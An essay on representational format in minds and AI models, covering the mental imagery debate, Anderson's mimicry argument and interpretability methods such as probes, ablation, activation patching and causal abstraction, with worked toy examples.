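Suppose a woman once learned the way to a friend's house and never thinks of it again. If format depended on the operations processes actually perform, her memory would have no format, which seems wrong. Most use-based accounts therefore appeal to the operations her brain could perform on the memory. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani can add that formats belong to systems, so the memory has the same format as her memories of routes she does recall.

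Brain damage makes the problem harder. If an injury destroyed the woman's ability to recall any route but left the stored states intact, nothing could operate on them, yet it would be odd to say that their format had changed. One reply draws on Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani's view that computational systems have functions, from design or from natural processes such as evolution, and can fail to perform them. A pocket calculator with dust in a transistor still has the function of adding. Likewise, the woman's memories could keep the format they had in a system whose function was to recall routes. This reply works for memories that something could once read, but not for structure that nothing has ever had the function of reading.

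### Structure that nothing exploits

Fintan Mallory and Corey Maley disagree about such structure. In *Formats of representation in large language models*, Mallory treats the number of dimensions along which a medium can vary as a question about the medium. Format, on his account, depends on which of those dimensions the operations that use the medium for representation are sensitive to. The two activations in the heading circle supply two dimensions. A process that only has to detect whether the animal is facing roughly north could check whether the first activation is above 0.5, and would respond to one dimension. We could add a hundred more activations to the medium without changing the format.

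Mallory also holds that a representation is structural only if relations between vehicles play a role in computations about relations between their contents. A system without such computations can still be analogue and tolerate small errors. On this view, the heading circle is analogue but not structural as long as the animal only rotates its vectors, and it becomes structural when a process compares two of them.

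Maley, who thinks analog and structural representation are the same thing, holds that the type of a representation doesn't depend on the computations that use it. An anemometer represents wind speed by how fast its head spins, and does little more than keep a running average. The Norden bombsight, an aiming device for bombers, represented wind speed by the angle of a dial, and several thousand moving parts processed that angle. Maley counts both as analog representations of wind speed. He also points out that including a mechanism in the definition of structural representation would exclude photographs.

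*Predication as Structural Representation; Concepts as Information Compression-Decompression Hubs* is closer to Maley on the definition. It cites a definition from C. R. Gallistel on which relations among the things represented must have corresponding relations among their representatives, but the relations among the representatives need not carry content. It also raises the concern that Shea's stricter definition may be at odds with the usual view in the sciences of the mind.

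Maley's examples all have some use, however small. A harder case is Artiga's suggestion that the map-like layout of the primary visual cortex might be a by-product of saving energy during brain development, and that later processing might not use it. Maley agrees that the layout alone wouldn't show that the cortex uses it to represent anything. We would need independent evidence, which he expects to include downstream effects in the case of brains and neural networks. So for Maley, use helps determine whether something is a representation and structure determines its type, whereas Mallory makes use part of the type.

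Much of this disagreement is about where to draw the line between representation and computation, but the two classifications of the heading circle are useful for different predictions. Mallory's predicts whether the animal can already judge how far it is from facing home. Maley's implies that the animal's vectors are in the right order for this judgement, and that the animal could learn to make it if it acquired a process that compares them.

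## Can behaviour reveal format if a different process could mimic it?

We could argue about the heading circle because we knew its numbers and the processes that worked on them. Nobody knows that much about a person's memory of a map. In the 1970s, psychologists tried to infer the format of mental images from how long people take to use them. Their disagreement, the imagery debate, is a good test of both accounts of format because each side could usually explain the other's results by changing its assumptions about processing.

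### Turning objects and scanning maps

Shepard and Metzler (1971), in *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects*, showed eight adults 1,600 pairs of line drawings. Each drawing showed ten cubes joined into an arm with three right-angled bends. In half of the pairs, the two objects had the same shape but differed in orientation by 0 to 180 degrees, in 20-degree steps. In the other half, one object was a mirror image of the other, so no rotation could make them match. People pulled one lever for "same" and another for "different".

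For matching pairs, the time people took rose in a straight line with the angle, from about 1 second at 0 degrees to between 4 and 6 seconds at 180 degrees, depending on the person, which is a rate of roughly 60 degrees a second. All eight people said they had imagined one object turning until it lined up with the other. Turns in depth took no longer than turns in the plane of the page, even though a turn in depth changes a drawing far more, making some lines longer and others shorter. So if people were turning something in their minds, it represented a solid object and was not just a flat copy of the drawing.

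Kosslyn, Reiser and Ball (1978), in *Visual Images Preserve Metric Spatial Information*, asked eleven students to memorise a map of an imaginary island with seven places, each pair a different distance apart. The students practised until they could draw every place within 0.64 centimetres of its true position. They then pictured the map from memory, focused on a named place and heard another word. If the word named a second place on the map, they imagined a black speck flying there in a straight line and pressed a button when it arrived. Average response times rose almost linearly with distance (r = 0.97).

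A list of places could produce a similar result if distant places had more entries between them. To rule this out, Kosslyn and colleagues ran another experiment with letters on a line. The target letter was about 5, 10 or 15 centimetres from the starting point, with zero, one or two letters in between. People took longer with more letters in between, but they also took longer over greater distances, however many letters there were.

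A list might still contain blank entries that mark off distance. To address this, Kosslyn and colleagues had a new group learn the island map, but asked them only to say as quickly as possible whether the second place was on it, without telling them to consult their image. The correlation between time and distance fell to 0.09. They argued that distance should have mattered here too if people had been working through blank entries.

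This argument doesn't rule out a list. Both groups learned the map in the same way, so they presumably stored the same thing and differed only in their task. The result shows that distance matters when people scan, but scanning could mean stepping through blank entries in a list, which a quick check of the names would skip.

### Distance in a functional space

Kosslyn and colleagues accepted that images are not objects and have no literal size or distance. They called images "quasi-pictorial" and held that images represent distance in the same way as the states that underlie seeing. Kosslyn's theory places images in a functional space, in which distance depends on how a process steps through the representation. The usual comparison is with a computer array, where the memory cells for two neighbouring points may be far apart, but a program that moves by row and column treats the points as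 neighbours.

Suppose an array has three rows and three columns, with the hut in row 1, column 3 and the well in row 2, column 1. A process that moves one row or one column at a time needs three steps to get from the hut to the well. Computers often store an array as a single line of cells, one row after another, so the hut is in the third cell and the well is in the fourth. A process that moves along this line needs one step. A process that can jump straight to any address needs one step between any two places. The stored values are the same in all three cases, but the number of steps between places depends on the process.

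Defined this way, functional space is a claim about use. It becomes a claim about structure if something in the system limits the available steps, such as connections that run only between cells for neighbouring points. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn (2002) similarly objects in *Mental imagery* that a functional space explains nothing, because theorists can give it any properties they like, unless they intend it to simulate a real spatial display. In that case, their theory is that there is a literal picture in the brain. A defender can reply that the limit on movement is part of the theory. If so, people scanning an image should be unable to skip the places in between.

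### What people know about seeing

Pylyshyn and Liam Bannon tested whether people could move their attention between places on an imagined map without scanning the space between them. They showed people a map with lights at the marked places, where turning one light on turned the previous one off. People then imagined the map and pressed a button when they could "see" the next light. Their response times were unrelated to the distance between the lights. In another experiment, people focused on one place on an imagined map and then gave its compass direction from a second place. This required focusing on the second place, but distance again had no effect.

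Pylyshyn argues that people asked to imagine something simulate what they would see if it happened. They draw on tacit knowledge, which they can use but may be unable to state. They know that a speck takes longer to fly further, so they take longer to imagine it. Someone who imagines a performance of the Minute Waltz in vivid detail should take about a minute, but we can't infer the format of the image from that time.

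Pylyshyn separates the two kinds of cause by asking whether a pattern is cognitively penetrable, meaning that it changes in a sensible way when people's beliefs or understanding of the task change. The mind's fixed mechanisms, which he calls its cognitive architecture, should not change in this way. Scanning times did, so he concludes that they don't reveal the architecture.

This is a strong reply to the scanning experiments but a weaker one to the rotation experiment. Shepard and Metzler asked people only for quick, accurate judgements, and anyone able to picture the object already turned would have saved several seconds on the hardest pairs. Perhaps people can skip to the next light because they already know what it will look like, whereas they have to work out how an unfamiliar object looks from a new angle. Tacit knowledge of how objects turn may help them work this out, but it doesn't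 explain why they couldn't do it faster.

Kosslyn, Thompson and Ganis (2002) replied that tacit knowledge does not fully explain the findings, and that it is unclear what kind of theory Pylyshyn wants instead. The second complaint is fair. Pylyshyn defends what he calls a null hypothesis, on which images have the same format as other thoughts and differ only in subject matter, but he admits that he doesn't really believe it. His point is that nobody has yet said clearly how the format of images differs.

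Borst and Kosslyn (2008) found that the rates at which people scanned mental images correlated highly with the rates at which they scanned things they could see. A general belief that longer journeys take longer would not predict this. But Pylyshyn holds that people use their skill at estimating times when they simulate, so he could say that they also reproduce their own scanning speed.

### Anderson's mimic

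The psychologist John Anderson argues in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* (1978) that behaviour alone cannot settle the question, because we can only test a format together with the processes that use it. Kosslyn and James Pomerantz had argued, for example, that if people stored descriptions instead of images, mentally rotating a figure by 180 degrees should be especially easy, because they could simply swap "left" and "right" and reverse the other relations. In fact, it takes the longest. Anderson answered that the image theory doesn't predict this either, since a computer can rotate a grid of dots by 180 degrees in one step as easily as by 10. Either theory has to add the assumption that people rotate things gradually.

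He then gave a general recipe for building a rival to any theory. Suppose a theory says that people store codes of kind C and transform them with a process P. Let f be a translation that gives each code in C its own code of some other kind, and let f⁻¹ be the reverse translation. A rival theory can say that people store the translated codes and transform them with this process:

P* = f P f⁻¹

The rival process translates a code back into C, applies P and translates the result into its own code. Where the first theory goes from a code c to P(c), the rival goes from f(c) to f(P(c)), the translation of the same result. The rival can also form its codes by translating the ones that the first theory assigns to each stimulus, and choose its responses by translating back, so that it gives the same response to every stimulus. Because it goes through a matching series of steps, it can also predict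 the same response times.

For instance, suppose the first theory's code is a picture of an arrow pointing up, and P turns it a quarter turn clockwise. The rival code is the phrase "arrow, 0 degrees". Under the recipe, the rival theory draws the arrow, turns the drawing and describes the result, which gives "arrow, 90 degrees". But simply adding 90 to the number gives the same answer.

In Anderson's example, a list of propositions describes the letter R by its lines, their lengths and the angles between them, with a separate entry for the direction the letter points. A process can turn the letter by changing that direction gradually, without using a picture at any stage. It could match the rate in the rotation experiment by adding one degree every sixtieth of a second.

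The recipe works only if the translation preserves every distinction in the original code and can be computed in both directions. The description "ten cubes, three bends", for example, can't replace an image in the rotation experiment, because it is true of both an object and its mirror image.

Matching the response times is harder, because the rival has to translate back, apply P and translate again in the time the first theory allows for P alone. In the rotation experiment, it would have about 17 milliseconds for each degree, during which a neuron firing 200 times a second fires about three times. Anderson answered that the rival could run faster, since too little was known about the brain to rule this out. He also expected that a shortcut, such as adding to an angle, would usually make the translations unnecessary. Artificial networks can also avoid a separate translation step. When we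 rotated the nine-patch image in activation space, the downstream unit's new weights undid the rotation in the same step that read the vector.

Anderson's argument is a bigger problem for structure-based accounts than for use-based ones. If structure fixes format, a grid of dots and a list of propositions have different formats, but we can't tell which one a person has from any pattern of answers and response times. On Klein's definition, they might not be different formats at all, because every operation on one has a counterpart on the other. Anderson was sympathetic to this conclusion and endorsed the feeling that the difference between a model and its mimic is almost meaningless. But accepting it makes it hard for a use-based theorist to say what distinguishes picture-like from sentence-like formats, which the notion of format was supposed to do.

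### How much the mimic costs

Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, objected that Anderson's theorem does not support his conclusions. The theorem guarantees that a rival exists, but not that it is simple or plausible, and Anderson himself thought that simplicity and plausibility could narrow the choice.

Suppose people match complicated shapes as quickly as simple ones, but take longer over longer strings of words. A theory with a single sentence-like code would have to say that the mind has a fast way of matching but doesn't use it for words, which Anderson thought "outrageously inefficient". Such results would be good evidence that people have two codes, but they wouldn't show that one is picture-like. That would also require knowing which processes are efficient for which code.

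He wasn't sure the results were real, either. The psychologists Lynn Cooper and Peter Podgorny had found that people recognised irregular polygons with 24 points as quickly as polygons with 6. But the wrong answers for the more complicated polygons had more points out of place, so people could have spotted them while remembering a smaller share of the shape.

*Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words* (Larkin and Simon 1987) draws a distinction that helps to show what response times can tell us. Two representations are informationally equivalent if we can infer everything in each from the other. They are computationally equivalent if, in addition, whatever we can infer quickly and easily from one we can also infer quickly and easily from the other. Larkin and Simon discuss diagrams and sentences on paper, but according to Waszek (2022), in *Informational equivalence but computational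 differences?*, the distinction came from the imagery debate, which Simon hoped to resolve.

One of their examples is a problem about pulleys:

1. A weight hangs from one end of a rope that runs over pulley A. The other end of the rope helps to hold up a second weight.
2. Pulley A hangs from a second rope, which runs over pulley B, under pulley C and up to the ceiling. Pulley B also hangs from the ceiling.
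3. Pulley C is attached to the second weight and helps to hold it up.

The ropes and pulleys weigh nothing, there is no friction and nothing moves. How heavy is the second weight compared with the first?

If the first weight is 1, the first rope pulls with a force of 1 along its whole length, so it pulls down on pulley A with a force of 1 on each side. The second rope holds up pulley A, so it must pull with a force of 2. It pulls up on both sides of pulley C, for a total of 4. The second weight hangs from pulley C and from the end of the first rope, so it weighs 4 + 1 = 5.

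Someone working from the sentences has to search them for each fact. The last step depends on a fact from item 1, that the first rope also helps hold up the second weight, and anyone who forgets it will get the wrong answer, 4. In a diagram, both supports meet at the second weight, and the reader can follow the ropes from one step to the next. Larkin and Simon attribute the diagram's advantage here mainly to this difference in search.

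The sentences and the diagram are informationally equivalent, but for most people they are not computationally equivalent. Larkin and Simon add that a diagram is largely useless to students who haven't learned to draw inferences from it, so its advantage depends on the reader as well as the diagram. Anderson's translation guarantees that two codes carry the same information, but whether they are equally easy to use depends on which operations the mind has and how fast they run. Response times can therefore support one format over another only if we have independent evidence about those operations.

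### Looking for pictures in the brain

Anderson allowed that physiological evidence could be decisive. He imagined researchers finding a grid of data on the surface of the brain that corresponded to a picture of an object, though he thought this unlikely. The early visual areas do contain something like his grid, because they are retinotopic, meaning that their layout mirrors that of the retina.

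In *Topographical representations of mental images in primary visual cortex* (1995), Kosslyn, Thompson and colleagues scanned people's brains while they visualised objects with their eyes closed. The primary visual cortex became active, and where it was most active depended on the size of the imagined object, as expected from the region's retinotopic layout. They took this as evidence that images are at least partly picture-like.

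The finding answers one of Pylyshyn's complaints, since he had said that spatial images explain something only if the space is literal. But it doesn't show that the spatial layout explains how people use images. Any activity in a retinotopic area has a spatial pattern, and Artiga's point that later processing may not use the layout applies here too. In 1999, Kosslyn and other colleagues disrupted the area with magnetic pulses, which slowed people's answers to questions about stripes they were imagining. This suggests that the activity matters to imagery, but not that its spatial arrangement does.

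Pylyshyn argues that even if all the reported brain findings were correct, they would not show that images are picture-like. The earlier experiments partly support him. Scanning times rose almost linearly with distance on the imagined island, but the cortex devotes much more space to the centre of gaze than to the edges, so equal distances on the island would not be equal distances on the cortex. Defenders of pictures could reply that people scan by sliding the whole pattern across the cortex until the target reaches the centre, but then the times depend on how the sliding works. In the rotation experiment, people mentally rotated objects in depth as quickly as in the plane of the page, which a flat pattern on the cortex doesn't explain.

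People with aphantasia report having no visual images. In *Imageless imagery in aphantasia revealed by early visual cortex decoding*, Chang and colleagues (2025) used activity in the primary visual cortex to identify what people were trying to imagine, and this worked equally well for people with and without aphantasia. In people with ordinary imagery, the patterns for imagining and seeing something were similar enough that a program trained on one could read the other. This didn't work in people with aphantasia.

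So the same area can carry information about what someone is trying to imagine, in a form that may or may not match seeing. The two groups may represent the same content in different formats, or people with aphantasia may represent less of it, for instance which pattern they are trying to imagine but few of its visual details. To decide between these explanations, we would need to know what later parts of the brain do with the activity.

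## How can researchers show that a neural network uses a structure found in its activations?

Psychologists had to infer the format of mental images from response times and brain scans. Researchers who study an artificial network can record every activation, change any of them and run the network again. This lets them test whether later layers rely on a structure, but some of their methods show only that the structure can be decoded from the activations.

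### What a probe can show

A probe is a small model that researchers train to read a variable out of a network's activations. To test whether a language model represents parts of speech, they collect its activation vectors for thousands of words in sentences, label each word as a noun, a verb and so on, and train the probe to predict the labels from the vectors. If the probe predicts the labels well on new sentences, the activations carry information about parts of speech in some form.

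However, the probe may have learned the task itself. For example, it could learn that the vector for "walk" goes with the label "verb" (*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, 2025). *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes checking for this with a control task, which gives each word a random label and keeps it wherever the word occurs, so "walk" might always count as an adverb. Because the labels are random, the network should not encode them, and the probe has to memorise them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If one probe scores 97% on the real task and 92% on the control task, and another scores 94% and 60%, the second is less accurate but more selective, so its accuracy is better evidence about the network.

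Hewitt and Liang found that popular probes for ELMo, an early language model, were not selective. Probes on its first layer identified parts of speech slightly more accurately than probes on its second, but the second-layer probes were much more selective. So which layer appears to represent parts of speech better depends on whether researchers compare accuracy or selectivity.

Control tasks also have problems. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that "love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others, whereas a control task gives it the same label in every sentence. The best model for a control task therefore only memorises labels, which makes the task unlike language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the probes were applied to a randomised model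 instead of a trained one, so this accuracy depends on the representations as well as on the probe.

Even a perfectly selective probe shows only that the information is available. The probe is a downstream process that researchers added, and the network itself may have no process that reads the same variable.

### Removing a direction

Suppose a small network controls a heater. Its two inputs code whether the room is cold and whether it is dark, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The first of its two middle units has the activity cold + dark, and the second has cold − dark. The output unit adds the two activities and turns the heater on if the total is more than 1.

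A probe can read darkness by subtracting the second activity from the first and halving the result. We can test whether the network uses darkness by ablating it, which means removing the component of the vector along the direction (1, −1). This replaces each activity with the average of the two.

| Room | Activation vector | Probe's reading of darkness | Vector after ablation | Heater before and after |
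|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm, light | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | Off |
| Warm, dark | (1, −1) | 1 | (0, 0) | Off |
| Cold, light | (1, 1) | 0 | (1, 1) | On |
| Cold, dark | (2, 0) | 1 | (1, 1) | On |

The probe is right every time, but removing darkness changes nothing, because it cancels out when the output unit adds the activities.

The choice of what to remove matters. The first unit is more active in the dark, but it also carries half of the signal for cold. If someone set that unit to zero to remove the signal for darkness, the heater would never come on, which might be mistaken for evidence that the network relies on darkness.

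An ablation that has no effect can mislead too. Suppose a third unit has an activity of 2 when the room is cold and 0 otherwise, and the output unit also adds this. If we remove the signal for cold from the first two units, the third keeps the heater working, even though the network normally uses all three. An ablation without effect is therefore good evidence that the network doesn't use a signal only if researchers have looked for other copies of the variable.

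### Swapping states between runs

Activation patching replaces part of a network's activations with the corresponding part from a run on a different input. If we run the original heater network on a warm, light room and copy in the component along (1, 1) from the run for a cold, light room, the heater comes on. If we instead copy in the component along (1, −1) from the run for a warm, dark room, the heater stays off.

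Patching shows what a particular value of a variable does, whereas ablation shows only what happens without the variable. Patching can also avoid states that never occur normally. Both patches produce vectors in the table, but setting the first unit to zero in a cold, light room produces (0, 1), which the network never produces by itself.

### A grid of words

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, gave language models a task that shows why these distinctions matter. They placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", on a four-by-four grid and took a random walk between horizontal and vertical neighbours. The prompt listed the words in the order visited but did not show the grid, and the models had to predict a word that could come next.

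The predictions of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, improved sharply after enough steps. Park and colleagues averaged the model's activation vectors for each word and plotted the averages along their first two principal components, the directions in which they varied most. The plot looked like the grid, with neighbouring words close together. The distances between neighbours reached their minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly, which suggested that the model first formed a representation of the grid and then used it to make predictions.

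To test this, they changed the first two principal components of the current word's vector to match another word's average, as if moving the word across the grid. The model's top prediction was then a neighbour of the new position 57% of the time, compared with 17% without the change. Changing three components raised this to 68%. They concluded that the components had some causal effect on the predictions but did not fully explain them.

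*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) proposes a simpler mechanism, based on attention heads, the components of a language model that copy information from one position in the text to another. Previous-token heads copy information about each word to the word after it. Induction heads use this information to find earlier occurrences of the current word and predict whatever followed them. Every step of the walk goes to a neighbour, so a word that followed the current one earlier is always a valid next step, and the model doesn't need a grid to predict it.

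Turning off the 32 heads that behaved most like induction heads reduced accuracy from about 0.90 to about 0.40, while turning off 32 random heads reduced it only to about 0.85. The grid remained visible without the induction heads, so the grid alone was not enough for good predictions. Turning off the top previous-token heads disrupted both the grid and the predictions.

Arditi suggests that the grid is a by-product of mixing each word's vector with those of its neighbours. Suppose four words in a row, A, B, C and D, start as (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). Every pair is about 1.41 apart. If we add to each word the average of its neighbours' vectors, A becomes (1, 1, 0, 0), B becomes (0.5, 1, 0.5, 0), C becomes (0, 0.5, 1, 0.5) and D becomes (0, 0, 1, 1). A is now 0.71 from B, 1.58 from C and 2 from D. The distances now reflect the order of the words, although nothing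 has used that order. Arditi got a clear grid in the same way from 16 random vectors.

Williams (2025) warns in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that a correspondence with one structure may be an artefact of a correspondence with another. Here the vectors may match the grid only because they reflect which words appeared next to each other. This explanation is incomplete because previous-token heads work from the start of the text, but the grid becomes clear only after many words. It must also explain why moving a word's components changed the predictions. Perhaps the change made the vector more like another word's, so the induction heads looked up what had followed that other word.

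### Can the model use the grid for anything else?

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, patched activations between prompts from a grid and a ring. The two prompts ended with the same word, and the researchers measured how strongly the model favoured that word's neighbours on the grid over its neighbours on the ring. They then copied the final word's vector from the grid run into the ring run and calculated:

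effect = (patched − ring) / (grid − ring)

An effect of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it transferred the whole preference. In late layers the transfer was almost complete. The patch also made the model favour grid neighbours that had never appeared next to the final word in the ring prompt, which the researchers took as evidence against pure copying.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because by a late layer the final word's vector probably contains much of the prediction, including anything that induction heads have copied from the grid prompt. That prompt was 1,400 words long, so it almost certainly included every pair of neighbours.

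Their other experiment is harder to explain as copying. They subtracted the average vector for ring prompts from the average for grid prompts and added a multiple of the difference to the vector in new ring prompts. This produced about 45% of the full shift towards the grid, while random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. The model therefore seems to have a usable signal for which kind of graph it is in. But this single direction only separates grids from rings and doesn't specify how the 16 words are laid out. Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that copying and a representation of the graph probably work together.

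In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could use the layout for a new purpose. They call a representation inert in a context if it plays no causal role in the response, even if a probe could decode it. In one experiment, they presented the walk either as the start of the model's reply, so that the model could continue it immediately, or in the user's message, so that a few formatting markers came before the prediction. The layout was about equally clear in the activations in both cases, but the four open models they tested reliably predicted valid next words only in the first.

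In another experiment, models read a walk followed by examples of a rule, such as matching each word with the word two rows below it. They applied the rule correctly to a new word about 40% of the time on the four-by-four grid, and generally did worse on larger grids. When the prompt stated each word's coordinates, some models scored above 75%, so difficulty with the rule doesn't fully explain the failures. The activations for words in the examples were also arranged less like a grid than those for the same words in the walk. The models may therefore have failed partly because the structure didn't carry over to where they needed it.

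Lepori and colleagues also tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. They did better when the words lay on a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. The Gemini models solved the task almost perfectly when the prompt gave the coordinates. Newer models may do better, but for the models in these studies, the layout in the activations poorly predicted what the model could do with it.

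### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction tests a more complete hypothesis than patching does. Researchers write down an algorithm that could solve the task, match its variables to parts of the network's state, and check whether changing a part has the same effect as changing its matching variable.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) includes a task in which a network sees two pairs of items and should answer "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. A natural algorithm works out whether each pair matches and then compares the results. Suppose both pairs match in input A, but the first pair doesn't match in input B. Researchers can run the network on both inputs and copy the part of its state thought to represent whether the first pair matches from run B into run A. The algorithm predicts that the answer for A will change from "yes"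 to "no". Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of such swaps in which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

A variable may be spread over many units, so researchers use an alignment map, a reversible function that turns the activation vector into a new list of numbers. They assign some of these numbers to each variable, swap them between runs, and reverse the function to get an activation vector back. With a linear map, such as the rotation of the nine-patch image, each variable occupies a set of directions, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be linear.

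Sutter and colleagues prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network that solves a task matches any algorithm for that task if researchers may use any reversible map between the network's states and the algorithm's variables. The main assumptions are that each layer's state still distinguishes every input, and that each layer has, for every possible output, a state that produces it. A flexible enough map can then read the algorithm's variables from the state and, after their values are swapped, give a state that produces the answer the algorithm predicts.

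The heater network shows how this works. Consider an algorithm that first works out whether exactly one of "cold" and "dark" is true, and then turns on the heater if this result differs from the answer to "dark". It gives the right answer for every room, although it is a strange way to control a heater. Let the map turn each activation vector into two numbers, the algorithm's intermediate result and darkness:

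- (0, 0), for warm and light, becomes (0, 0).
- (1, −1), for warm and dark, becomes (1, 1).
- (1, 1), for cold and light, becomes (1, 0).
- (2, 0), for cold and dark, becomes (0, 1).

Copying the intermediate result from the cold, dark room into the cold, light room gives (0, 0). The map turns this back into the vector for a warm, light room, so the heater turns off. The algorithm predicts the same result, since both of its values are now 0. The network's output matches the algorithm's for all 16 ways of pairing the rooms, although the network never calculates the intermediate result. A linear map can't do this, because it would have to send (2, 0), the sum of (1, −1) and (1, 1), to (2, 1).

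The map plays the same role as the translation in Anderson's argument about mental images, and it works in practice as well as in theory. With a nonlinear map, Sutter and colleagues reached over 80% accuracy on the matching-pairs task in a network with random weights. They also tested the Pythia language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". Nonlinear maps perfectly matched an algorithm for this task to models with random weights, which couldn't do the task.

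### What justifies a limit on the map?

Linear maps gave more believable results. They came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained language model, and their accuracy broadly followed the model's own. But Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify preferring linear maps, which sometimes still scored higher than the model. They compare this problem to the debate about probes, which never produced an agreed way to balance a probe's accuracy against its complexity. Researchers can apply control tasks to alignment maps too, or give more credit to simpler maps. That preference is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why a network's own code should be simple.

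Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, offer a better reason. Attention heads and the final step that scores possible next words read the activation vector through weighted sums, so any variable they read must lie along directions that stay the same in every context. To test this, they trained a small transformer with a nonlinear final step to do division modulo 97, where numbers wrap round to 0 at 97. The network reached about 95% accuracy, but a linear probe on the same activations got only about 20%. In some runs, the network arranged the numbers in a circle anyway, and the linear probe then worked.

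The argument supports a limit to linear maps only where the next component is linear. Transformers also contain nonlinear components, and for these it might be better to allow any map the next component could compute by itself. The limit has to depend on the next component alone, because the remaining layers together might be able to compute almost anything the map does.

A use-based account that adopts this limit reintroduces structure, since it counts only some relations among vectors, such as lying along a shared direction. Maley and Greenberg also had to count only some relations, those they considered natural. But the use-based account chooses relations by what the next component responds to, so a defender of use can accept the choice without conceding that structure alone fixes format. The limit isn't sufficient, though, because darkness in the heater network lies along a direction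 that the output unit could have read but doesn't.

Researchers can also rule out contrived maps by testing them on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues found that the match largely broke down when the test sentences used names that were not in the map's training data. A map that works only for familiar names is closer to a lookup table than to a description of the network. This resembles Shea's point that an organised family of representations lets one mechanism deal with new cases. The heater network can't be tested this way because it has only four possible states. To reject the strange algorithm, we have to look at the weights, which show that the output unit adds two activities.

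## Do error patterns and response times reveal an analog format in minds and models?

Researchers can read the weights of the heater network but not those of a person comparing two numbers, so psychologists look for processing signatures. These are patterns of errors, response times or capacity limits that researchers take as evidence of a format. They reason that this format would produce the pattern with plausible processes, while other formats would need contrived ones. Psychologists treated the time people take to rotate an imagined object as one such signature. The best-known signature of an analog format comes from a simpler task, judging which of two quantities is larger.

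### Weber's law and the distance effect

In the 1830s the physiologist Ernst Weber found that the smallest difference people can notice between two stimuli grows in proportion to the stimuli themselves:

ΔS / S = k

Here S is the size of a stimulus, such as its weight or brightness, and ΔS is the smallest change that a person reliably notices. The constant k is the Weber fraction. Someone with a Weber fraction of 0.2 for numbers of dots can only just tell 10 dots from 12, and 100 dots from 120. The differences are 2 and 20, but the ratio is the same, so the two comparisons are equally hard.

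Moyer and Landauer (1967) found a related pattern with written digits. People were quicker to judge which of two digits was larger when the numbers were further apart, so 1 against 9 took less time than 1 against 2. This numerical distance effect is surprising because nobody has trouble telling the digits apart. Someone who had memorised the answers for the only 36 pairs of different digits from 1 to 9 should find them all about equally easy, and someone who counted up from one digit to the other would take longest over 1 and 9.

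The usual explanation is that people convert each digit into a position on a "mental number line", where neighbours are harder to tell apart. People also compare 1 and 2 faster than 8 and 9, although both pairs differ by one. This size effect suggests that the line is compressed, with larger numbers closer together.

### Two scales, one pattern

The philosopher Jacob Beck argued in 2019 that Weber's law is evidence that perception is analog, because an analog format explains the law better than a numeral-like one. If some neural quantity grows with the brightness of a light, similar lights have similar vehicles, and a little noise will make people confuse them. The numerals for 10 and 12 are no easier to confuse than those for 10 and 20.

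Similar vehicles aren't enough to produce Weber's law, though. It also matters how the scale is spaced and how much noise there is at each point. Suppose a number *n* produces an internal value that varies randomly around some average, and a person picks whichever number produced the larger value. The averages might be evenly spaced, with a constant standard deviation of 1.5 or with one that grows as 0.15*n*. Or the average might be the natural logarithm of *n*, with a constant standard deviation of 0.15. If the noise follows a bell curve, people would choose correctly this often:

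| Numbers compared | Even scale, constant noise | Even scale, growing noise | Logarithmic scale, constant noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 11 | 68% | 67% | 67% |
| 100 and 110 | over 99.9% | 67% | 67% |
| 10 and 12 | 83% | 80% | 80% |
| 100 and 120 | over 99.9% | 80% | 80% |

If the scale is even and noise grows in proportion to the number, the gap between 100 and 120 is ten times the gap between 10 and 12, but the noise is also ten times larger, so the two pairs are equally hard to tell apart. The same is true on a logarithmic scale with constant noise, where both gaps equal the logarithm of 1.2. Only an even scale with constant noise violates Weber's law. An experiment that only asks which number is larger is unlikely to distinguish the two models that fit the law.

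Asking for the midpoint between two numbers might distinguish an even scale from a logarithmic one. Someone who picks the midpoint between 10 and 40 directly on the scale would choose 25 on the first and 20 on the second. But a process that converted the logarithms back into numbers before finding the midpoint would also give 25. AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, note that young children and people with little schooling tend to place numbers logarithmically along a line, and that formal education shifts them towards even spacing. Schooling might change the scale itself or only how people use it.

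Beck doesn't need to settle this, because both scales are analog. His argument is in more danger if symbols could produce the same patterns.

### Could symbols produce the same patterns?

The distance effect alone is easy to produce with symbols. Computers store numbers as strings of 0s and 1s, and a program can compare two strings by reading from the left and stopping at the first place where they differ. It stops at the first place for 1 (0001) and 9 (1001), and at the fourth for 8 (1000) and 9. Across all pairs of digits from 1 to 9, it takes an average of 3.1 steps for neighbours, 2.1 for digits two apart, 1.6 for digits four apart, and one for digits seven or eight apart.

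The pattern for individual pairs is much less regular. The program needs one step to compare 7 (0111) with 8 (1000) but four to compare 8 with 9 (1001). Times for each pair are therefore better evidence about format than average times for each numerical distance.

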